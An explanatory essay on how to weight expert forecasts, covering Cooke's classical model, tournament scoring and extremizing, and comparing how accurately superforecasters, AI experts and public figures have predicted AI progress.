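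Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to forecast the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, nine or more wins would happen by luck about one time in five.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, confirmed half of Clemen's numbers but argued that the procedure was biased. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often, so both deserve the same weight. Removing one tail leaves one extra head, which makes the first expert look four times as good, so the pooled forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing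 a head favours the second expert in the same way. Each removal shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about the missing toss, which makes performance weighting look worse than it is.

The objection is sound, but the example also supports Clemen's side. A single toss made one expert's weight four times the other's, and it is risky to base a real decision on weights that sensitive.

Cooke ran a different test on 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each. He split the questions in half, set the weights on one half, scored the forecasts on the other, and swapped the halves. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a result this good would happen by chance fewer than five times in a thousand. But each study supplied two comparisons with the same experts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

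Colson and Cooke ran a more thorough test on 33 later studies, whose panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They set the weights on 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the forecasts on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, and its combined score was typically 1.4 times as high. When the same questions were used to set and test the weights, it beat equal weighting in 32 studies, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high.

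The gain came from narrower ranges. On new questions, performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones but slightly less well calibrated. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found the same pattern when they extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42 of the 49, although its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A minister who needs a usable range for next year's flood damage may accept worse calibration in exchange for a narrower range, but someone worried mainly about overconfidence might not.

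The evidence has two further limits. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the larger tests, and those tests picked the winner using the same measure that the weights are designed to maximise. Cooke and colleagues also compared the methods by how close each pooled median came to the truth, which the classical model doesn't reward. Averaging the experts' medians with equal weights gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting, but averaging their full probability distributions with equal weights gave errors only about 13% larger. Even this comparison favours performance weighting, because it used the same questions that had set the weights.

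In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) also found that the pooling method mattered a lot. They applied the classical model to the Great Barrier Reef predictions described in the previous section, which came from 58 people in eight groups. Averaging probabilities instead of quantiles, with equal weights in both cases, raised the typical group's combined score from 0.14 to 0.41. Performance weighting sometimes raised scores further, but the researchers stress that nobody can count on an improvement in advance.

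### Are differences between experts real or just luck?

Equal weighting would be the obvious choice if experts differed only through luck, for example because one was tired or got easier questions. Cooke and colleagues tested whether this was so by randomly redistributing the answers to each seed question among the panel's members, so that each "scrambled expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. This removes any lasting difference in skill. They did this 1,000 times per panel and compared the scrambled panels with the real one.

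If only luck separated the experts, a real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of its scrambled versions in about 2 or 3 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some scores in the real panels were also lower than scrambling could easily produce. Some experts were therefore consistently better or worse than others across a whole questionnaire, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

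They also argue that this result refutes the view that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights, but that doesn't follow. Experts may differ in skill, yet a ten-question test may measure the difference so poorly that the resulting weights make forecasts worse. The tests on new questions are better evidence, and they favour performance weighting by a smaller margin.

### Different scoring rules can pick different experts

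Clemen also questioned whether experts score best by answering each question honestly. The calibration score depends on the overall share of answers that fall within an expert's ranges, so an expert whose ranges have contained every answer so far could give a deliberately absurd range on the next question to bring that share closer to 90%. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because it rewards honesty on each question separately.

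Cooke replied that rewarding honest answers and finding good experts are different goals. He imagined two weather forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts, 100 at each of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as the forecasts imply. For the second, it never rains on the days given less than 50% and always rains on the days given more. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the second is far from it, yet the second has a much better Brier score (0.08 against 0.17, where lower is better).

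Cooke takes this as a reason not to choose experts by adding up scores on individual forecasts. But the second forecaster has perfect resolution, so anyone who noticed the pattern could use the forecasts to tell which days would be dry. The classical model would give this forecaster almost no weight, while a Brier-based method would prefer them, so a policymaker who asks for people with good track records has to say which kind of accuracy matters.

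### Can citations replace a test?

Seed questions take time to write, so organisers would like a quicker way to set weights. They could use citations, which are also a form of reputation. In *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang tried this on seven expert panels from a European and American study of nuclear accidents. They weighted each expert by the number of papers in which the other panel members had cited them.

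Citation weights beat equal weights on four of the seven panels, and on a fifth all the methods failed. Performance weights beat both on every panel, but they had an advantage because they were tested on the same questions used to set them. On the panel studying early health effects, citation weights did much worse than equal weights, with a calibration score of 0.002 compared with 0.09.

The most-cited experts weren't reliably the most accurate. In the six panels where the comparison made sense, rankings by citations and by accuracy agreed well in two, ran in opposite directions in one, and showed no clear pattern in the other three. Seven small panels are too few to settle the matter, but the results fit the weak link between peer standing and accuracy that Burgman and colleagues found. Citations may be slightly better than nothing for identifying accurate experts, but they are a poor substitute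 for testing them.

### How tournaments weight forecasters

The classical model suits quantities, whereas surveys of AI risk mostly ask for the probability that an event will happen. Hanea and Nane note that the version of the model for such questions needs many more seed questions and has rarely been used. Tournament methods are closer to the dispute about AI because they pool probabilities for yes-or-no events.

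Choosing superforecasters is the bluntest of these methods. As Colson and Cooke point out, it gives a weight of zero to 98% of the participants. The Good Judgment Project also used a more gradual approach, weighting people by past accuracy and by how often they updated their forecasts. A simple weight of this kind is

$$w_i \propto a_i^{\,\gamma} f_i^{\,\delta}$$

where $a_i$ measures person $i$'s past accuracy, $f_i$ is how often they update, and the organiser picks the exponents $\gamma$ and $\delta$ by seeing what worked on earlier questions. An exponent of 0 ignores that factor altogether, and a larger one spreads the weights further apart.

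An organiser can use how often people update their forecasts to identify who is following the questions closely, even before any question resolves. But updating depends on free time as well as diligence, and people who know the formula can raise their weight by making trivial changes. It is also of little use for judging forecasts for 2100, which nobody has much reason to revise every week.

After weighting, the project pushed the pooled probability $p$ away from 50%, a step that forecasters call extremizing:

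$$p^* = \frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}, \qquad a>1$$

With $a=2$, a pooled estimate of 70% becomes about 84%. This adjustment makes sense because people often hold different evidence. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all five clues would be about 98.6% sure. If all five had found the same clue, 70% would be right. The correct amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

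Extremizing has a large effect on estimates of AI risk. A fairly mild $a=1.5$ lowers the first section's equally weighted geometric estimate for human extinction from 1.1% to 0.11%, without any new information about AI.

For rare events, the adjustment can move the estimate in the wrong direction. The formula uses 50% as the starting point, but few people start there when asked about extinction. Suppose two people both start at 0.1%, and each finds separate evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Each then says about 1%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say about 9%, so the pooled estimate should go up, but the formula pushes it down. An organiser who uses a tournament's method for a survey on AI catastrophe can therefore bias the result without choosing anyone's weight.

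The psychologists David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed another method, which weights people by how much they improve the group's forecasts. For each resolved question, it compares the group's Brier score with and without a given person, then averages the differences over these questions. People who improve the group's score get weight in proportion to their contribution, and the others get none.

Suppose three people give an event 60%, 60% and 90%, and it happens. The group's average is 70%, for a Brier score of 0.09. Without the person who said 90%, the average would be 60% and the score 0.16, so that person's contribution is 0.07. Without one of the people who said 60%, the average would be 75% and the score 0.0625, so that person made the group slightly worse. If the event hadn't happened, the contribution of the person who said 90% would have been −0.13. The method gives most weight to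 people who are right when the others are wrong, and very little to an accurate person who agrees with everyone else. Budescu and Chen tested it on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, and found that it beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average of forecasts does as well as more elaborate combinations, a pattern they call the forecast combination puzzle. This happens largely because the best weights are unknown, and estimating them from a short record introduces errors.

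Suppose two forecasters predict the same quantity. Neither leans high or low, their errors are unrelated, and their average squared errors are 1 and 1.5. If the better one gets weight $w$, the pooled forecast has an average squared error of $w^2+1.5(1-w)^2$:

| Weight on the better forecaster | Average squared error of the pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.625 |
| 60% | 0.600 |
| 70% | 0.625 |
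| 80% | 0.700 |
| 100% | 1.000 |

The best possible weight on the better forecaster is 60%, which reduces the error by only 4% compared with equal weights. Any weight above 70% does worse than equal weights. A 4-to-1 weighting, like the ones in the first section, raises the error by 12%. If a lucky streak makes the worse forecaster look better, favouring that person raises the error even more.

Finding out who is better also takes a long record. Suppose two forecasters' true Brier scores differ by 0.02, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, meaning that it typically varies by about that much from one question to the next. The standard error, which is the likely size of the error in the average difference over $n$ questions, is $0.15/\sqrt{n}$. For the gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, we need

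$$0.02 = 2\times\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{0.30}{0.02}\right)^2 = 225$$

With 225 resolved questions, the chance of passing the threshold is still only about 50%, because the measured gap will be smaller than the true gap about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 450 questions. The 2022 tournament on existential risk had 38 resolved questions, which would give a standard error of 0.024, larger than the gap itself.

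Even after only 38 questions, the better of these two forecasters would be ahead about four times in five. A lead at that point is good evidence for giving the leader somewhat more weight, but poor evidence for giving them much more.

Bigger differences take far fewer questions to detect. With the same standard deviation, a gap of 0.10 would reach two standard errors after only 9 questions, or after 36 if the standard deviation were twice as large. This probably explains why the classical model can work with about ten seed questions. About three-quarters of the 530 experts Cooke and colleagues reviewed had calibration scores below 0.05, so a short test could find many people who were badly wrong about their own uncertainty.

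An organiser can use a short test to screen out the worst forecasters, but shouldn't expect it to rank the good ones. If an AI risk panel has forecast only a few dozen questions that have since been resolved, it makes sense to drop or heavily discount people whose scores are clearly poor and keep the remaining weights close to equal.

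## Who has forecast AI progress most accurately?

At least one panel that estimated the risk from AI now has a short track record. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, the median subject expert gave AI a far higher chance of causing human extinction than the median superforecaster did. Nobody can check those estimates yet, but the tournament also asked about nearer events, such as how well AI systems would do on particular tests, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Later surveys have asked mainly about AI, and AI systems have already exceeded many of the forecasts those surveys collected.

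### How the 2022 tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. According to the institute's post on biological risks, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were subject experts. Some accounts swap these numbers, but the post also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so its figures are almost certainly right.

The superforecasters had either earned the label in the Good Judgment Project or done very well in later tournaments. The institute found its experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. The experts weren't a representative sample. The institute thought its 14 biology experts were probably more worried than their profession as a whole, and eight of them were graduate students.

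Participants went through four stages, starting with individual forecasts and written reasons. They later joined teams, which debated the questions, agreed on a forecast, and wrote down the strongest case for it and the best arguments for higher and lower numbers. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good reasoning. They couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for the long-run questions, so they scored those on how well participants predicted other people's forecasts.

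*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. Some participants also complained about careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

### Equal accuracy overall, but not on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and subject experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the median participant and one at the 57th percentile, and it wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated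 members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

On AI, though, the superforecasters did clearly worse. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
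| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well, since even the subject experts gave each of these four outcomes less than a 50% chance. But the probabilities they gave were 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. The outcomes weren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that speed was likely to get all four wrong. If they had been independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the subject experts by about 65 to 1. If they were completely dependent, the evidence would favour the subject experts by only about 3 to 1.

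The subject experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on other topics, particularly climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have done better because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and progress in AI happened to speed up.

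The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, failed to beat either rule. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The rules' success doesn't show that they would do well on a question about a sudden change.

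Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The median forecast probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat trend extrapolation. For most of these 38 questions, a policymaker would have gained more by using the median forecast than by deciding whether experts or superforecasters deserved more trust. The AI questions are the exception, because both groups' estimates were too low and taking the median can't remove an error that everyone shares.

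### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. The 421 participants were mostly followers of the site and were unusually concerned about AI. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction from "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half expected such machines by 2030. About 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

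Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
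| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but FrontierMath was easier to predict than it appears from the table. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-Bench Verified. Roughly two-thirds of participants answered after that announcement, so they had to predict a rise to 40% from 24% rather than from 2%.

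The biggest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test. Some participants thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others reasoned from the difficulty of the test and gave too little weight to how fast scores had been rising.

Participants forecast revenue much less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many also assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, when it grew about 4.8-fold, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

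They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. This matters for judging the group, because people who expected everything connected with AI to happen fast would have got this wrong.

Survey participants who expected machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, though the later group did very slightly better. But 90% of participants expected it by 2040, so "later" usually meant the 2030s. The survey therefore doesn't show how accurate someone who expected it in 2080 would have been, and many established AI researchers held views closer to that.

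The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organisation's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These ranks cover only staff who agreed to be named, so weaker results may be missing. The organisation is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, so it has a strong prior expectation of fast progress. That expectation can't fully explain where its staff had the largest advantage, which was on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern, where change was slower. It may explain their worst results, since they expected too much progress on SWE-Bench Verified or RE-Bench.

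The organisers ran a second round, in which participants forecast benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion for 2026. Entries closed on 25 January that year, and there are no final results yet.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, which surveys the same people about AI every month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry employees and policy researchers. The institute chose the kind of people policymakers would be most likely to consult, including highly cited scientists and people on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because all three groups answer the same questions,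 the panel compares people chosen largely for reputation with people chosen for track record.

The institute ties part of the pay to accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honest answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each person's own uncertainty, so the choice of expert makes a large difference to the answer.

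Early results show that almost everyone on the panel expected AI to improve more slowly than it did:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
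| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The panel's programming forecast was much too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached it by the time the institute published the forecasts. A reader of the post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three. On a test this small, one model can raise the record a long way without a comparable jump in what AI can do.

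The time measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then checks which of those tasks an AI can complete. A time horizon of three hours at 80% success means the AI succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a person about three hours. When the institute asked the panel in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel had expected a rise of about that size to take until December.

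### Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

Todd isn't a neutral judge. He belongs to the panel, he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and his article grades his own forecasts. He did report his misses. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% a year before that. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

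Reviewing forecasts before their target date also makes cautious forecasters look worse. A forecast of a record score for 2030 can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, because a record never falls, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. Suppose a panel makes ten such forecasts, five too low and five too high. A review in 2026 might identify several of the low ones but none of the high ones. Forecasts for dates that have passed are a fairer test. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, but nearly right on two of those four. People did underestimate progress, though probably by less than a list of overtaken 2030 forecasts suggests.

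Todd ranks experts above superforecasters, but Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than experts in the panel's first surveys. Both groups' median forecasts were far below the actual results, so the difference between the groups was small compared with the error they shared. Cautious forecasts were right on some questions, however. Todd notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

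By spring 2026 the superforecasters had overtaken the experts on at least one important measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate in 2028 on software tasks that take people eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Todd had forecast a time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 and judged in October that this was on track, so the superforecasters' date looks the best of the three.

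The superforecasters had also changed their minds more. The institute asked the panel in both 2025 and 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts' average, which rose from 7.86 to 8.06. A policymaker who had concluded from the 2022 tournament that superforecasters don't understand AI would have been relying on outdated evidence.

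### Biologists, virologists and AI researchers

Expertise in a field doesn't seem to help much in predicting when AI will match that field's experts. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

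One question was when AI would match a top team of human virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virus experiments. Most participants thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030. The institute then ran the comparison with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Neither the biologists nor the generalists with forecasting track records had generally expected this so soon.

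The mistake also affected the biologists' estimates of risk. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. The 0.3% figure rested partly on a belief about AI that was already out of date, so by the experts' own reasoning the risk was up to five times higher. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* adds that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the estimate back down to 0.4%. A minister who used the 0.3% figure without checking the assumption about AI behind it would have underestimated the value of those safeguards.

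AI researchers have also been badly wrong about AI. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate, although formally validating the result could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

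The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did much better on a similar question in mid-2025. Its experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, since the panel's question also counted substantial help and its members had seen another half-year of progress. The panel also had a financial reason to think carefully, whereas earlier surveys of AI experts generally paid participants the same amount regardless of accuracy, according to Murphy and colleagues.

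### What separates the better forecasters?

Knowing about AI seems to help, but a senior position in the field is a poor sign of the right kind of knowledge. Subject experts did better than superforecasters on the 2022 tournament's AI questions, and experts on the later panel did better than the public. But published AI researchers were wrong by decades about mathematics. On the panel, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave very similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. If training in machine learning made people much better at forecasting progress, the computer scientists' forecasts would probably differ more from the economists'.

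FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between junior forecasters and established experts. At the turn of 2025, the self-selected, mostly junior participants in the AI Digest survey gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of that year, which was almost exactly right. In August 2025, Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel, which was made up of highly cited scientists and other prominent experts. This is only one benchmark, and the two surveys may have counted scores slightly differently, but reputation clearly didn't identify the better forecasters here. The junior group probably did well because its members followed AI news closely and had just seen o3's score.

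Extending trends explains more of the good forecasts, provided people extend the right trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave this as a reason to hope that AI experts could foresee progress. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and experts could use similar trends to forecast AI.

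Forecasters still have to decide how to draw the trend. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 5% to 10% in six months. Someone who adds five points every six months will predict 20% a year later, and someone who doubles the score each time will predict 40%. Todd says that he made the first kind of mistake in early 2025, by failing to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. (Doubling can't continue for ever, since no score can exceed 100%, so the method becomes unreliable near the top of the scale.)

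He also didn't know whether to extend the slower long-run trend in AI progress or the faster one that began in 2024. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster one. Cautious forecasters usually have good reason to expect an unusual spell to end. That habit probably serves superforecasters well on elections and wars, but it made them less accurate about AI from 2022 to 2025.

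Extrapolating trends works best for quantities that have been measured regularly. Epoch AI suggests that participants in the AI Digest survey did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Forecasters had no trend to extend for the mathematics results, because AI had not yet solved any famous open problems. FrontierMath scores were available, but Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and producing new ideas.

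People who expected fast progress from the start have also done well, but it is hard to tell whether they understood AI better or were lucky in their general outlook. Most of the surprises since 2022 have been in the same direction, so a person who always guessed high would have a good record on AI benchmarks without what we earlier called resolution, the skill of telling one question from another. To detect that skill, we need questions on which these forecasters guessed too high as well as questions on which they guessed too low. There are a few of the first kind, including SWE-Bench Verified, public concern about AI, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which he thinks may be too high. In the AI Digest survey, which had questions of both kinds, people who expected machine intelligence early did no better than others.

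This favours weighting people by their record on AI questions. Superforecasters with good records on geopolitics still underestimated AI, as did the conference authors, despite their strong reputations in AI research. But the relevant records are still short, and the questions are so closely related that 20 of them may provide little more information than three or four independent ones. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually provide a better test. It adds questions every month on subjects from electricity use to hiring, and Murphy and colleagues plan to identify its most accurate members and compare their views with everyone else's.

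## How should the public predictions of prominent AI figures be scored?

Forecasting panelists answer precise questions with numbers and deadlines. Hinton, Amodei and other famous people mostly make their predictions in interviews, essays and social media posts, so somebody has to turn each remark into a precise forecast before anyone can score it.

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) describes a hypothetical financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is coming in the markets, says nobody can know when, and claims credit whenever prices fall. Nobody can score the warning because it has no date and no probability. Many well-known predictions about AI also lack a date, a probability, or both.

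### What exactly did they predict?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. It required AI to have displaced radiologists by about 2021, but the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

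Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was clearly bad, since the country now has a shortage of them. But he predicted that AI would outperform radiologists, and hospitals could keep hiring them even if it did, for instance because someone has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. His prediction was probably wrong too, at least if he meant the whole job, but a grader would need accuracy studies from around 2021 to settle that, and the ledger uses employment figures.

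He also gave no probability. The Brier penalty for a miss is 0.90 if "completely obvious" meant 95%, and 0.56 if it meant 75%.

Amodei said in March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The ledger also lists this as a miss. The prediction was plainly wrong if he meant all the world's code, but it would have been closer to the truth if he meant code at AI companies, where programmers adopted these tools early. His phrase, "the code", could mean either.

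A question's deadline matters as much as its wording. Todd found that things AI company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Suppose an event happens after a year, when one person had expected it in six months and another in ten years. The second person scores better on a question with a six-month deadline, and the first scores better on one with a two-year deadline. If a grader uses only one deadline, that choice partly determines who scores better.

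Sceptics are hard to score for similar reasons. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made what Todd describes as one of the few correct forecasts of AI's recent progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, so Marcus's dismissal looks badly wrong. But he gave no number, and "pure fantasy" could mean either that the predicted progress would take longer or that it would never happen.

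Other sceptical views have held up. The ledger lists misses for Elon Musk, who predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and for OpenAI's Sam Altman, who predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Marcus deserves credit only if he disputed these predictions beforehand.

### Which predictions should count?

The ledger collects predictions labeled the "loudest". Four of the five settled by September 2026 were misses, so a person who rejected every prediction would have been right about four of the five. This is partly because bold claims attract attention and are more likely to fail. A sample of famous predictions therefore makes prominent people look worse than a sample of everything they said.

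Choosing the people in advance helps avoid bias. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu chose people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He then had to pick better predictors from memory, which he acknowledged could bias the comparison. His result is also a useful baseline, because a poor record is weak evidence about a particular futurist if nearly all futurists have one.

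The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, avoids the selection problem by grading every prediction it has published. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. But the 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because the predictions have no probabilities. It would show excellent calibration if the writers thought each prediction had about an even chance, and very poor calibration if they were nearly certain.

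### Garfinkel's case for discounting Yudkowsky

The most detailed dispute over one person's record concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to popularise the idea that advanced AI could kill everybody. By 2022 he was calling this close to certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone else, but argued that his record was mixed and showed a habit of making dramatic claims too confidently. Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other smart people who had spent a long time on the question.

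One of Garfinkel's six examples was that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly taken his earlier mistakes into account. The table lists the other five, with a judgment of whether anyone can score each one.

| Date | What Yudkowsky predicted or argued | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and probably lead to extinction | Yes, the date was wrong |
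| 2001 | His team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Yes, wrong |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power could suddenly produce a world-changing AI | Not yet, though the huge computing budgets behind today's AI count against it |
| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was around 50% | No |
| Mid-2010s | A theorem about rational choice supports the case that AI is dangerous | No, this is an argument and not a forecast |

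Only two of these are dated predictions that have resolved. Yudkowsky was in his early twenties or younger when he made them, and he called the second a guess.

Critics objected to Garfinkel's choice of examples. He had already called them cherry-picked and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had read old essays and mailing lists and written down the examples that came to mind. He also conceded that his essay hadn't properly supported its main claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky.

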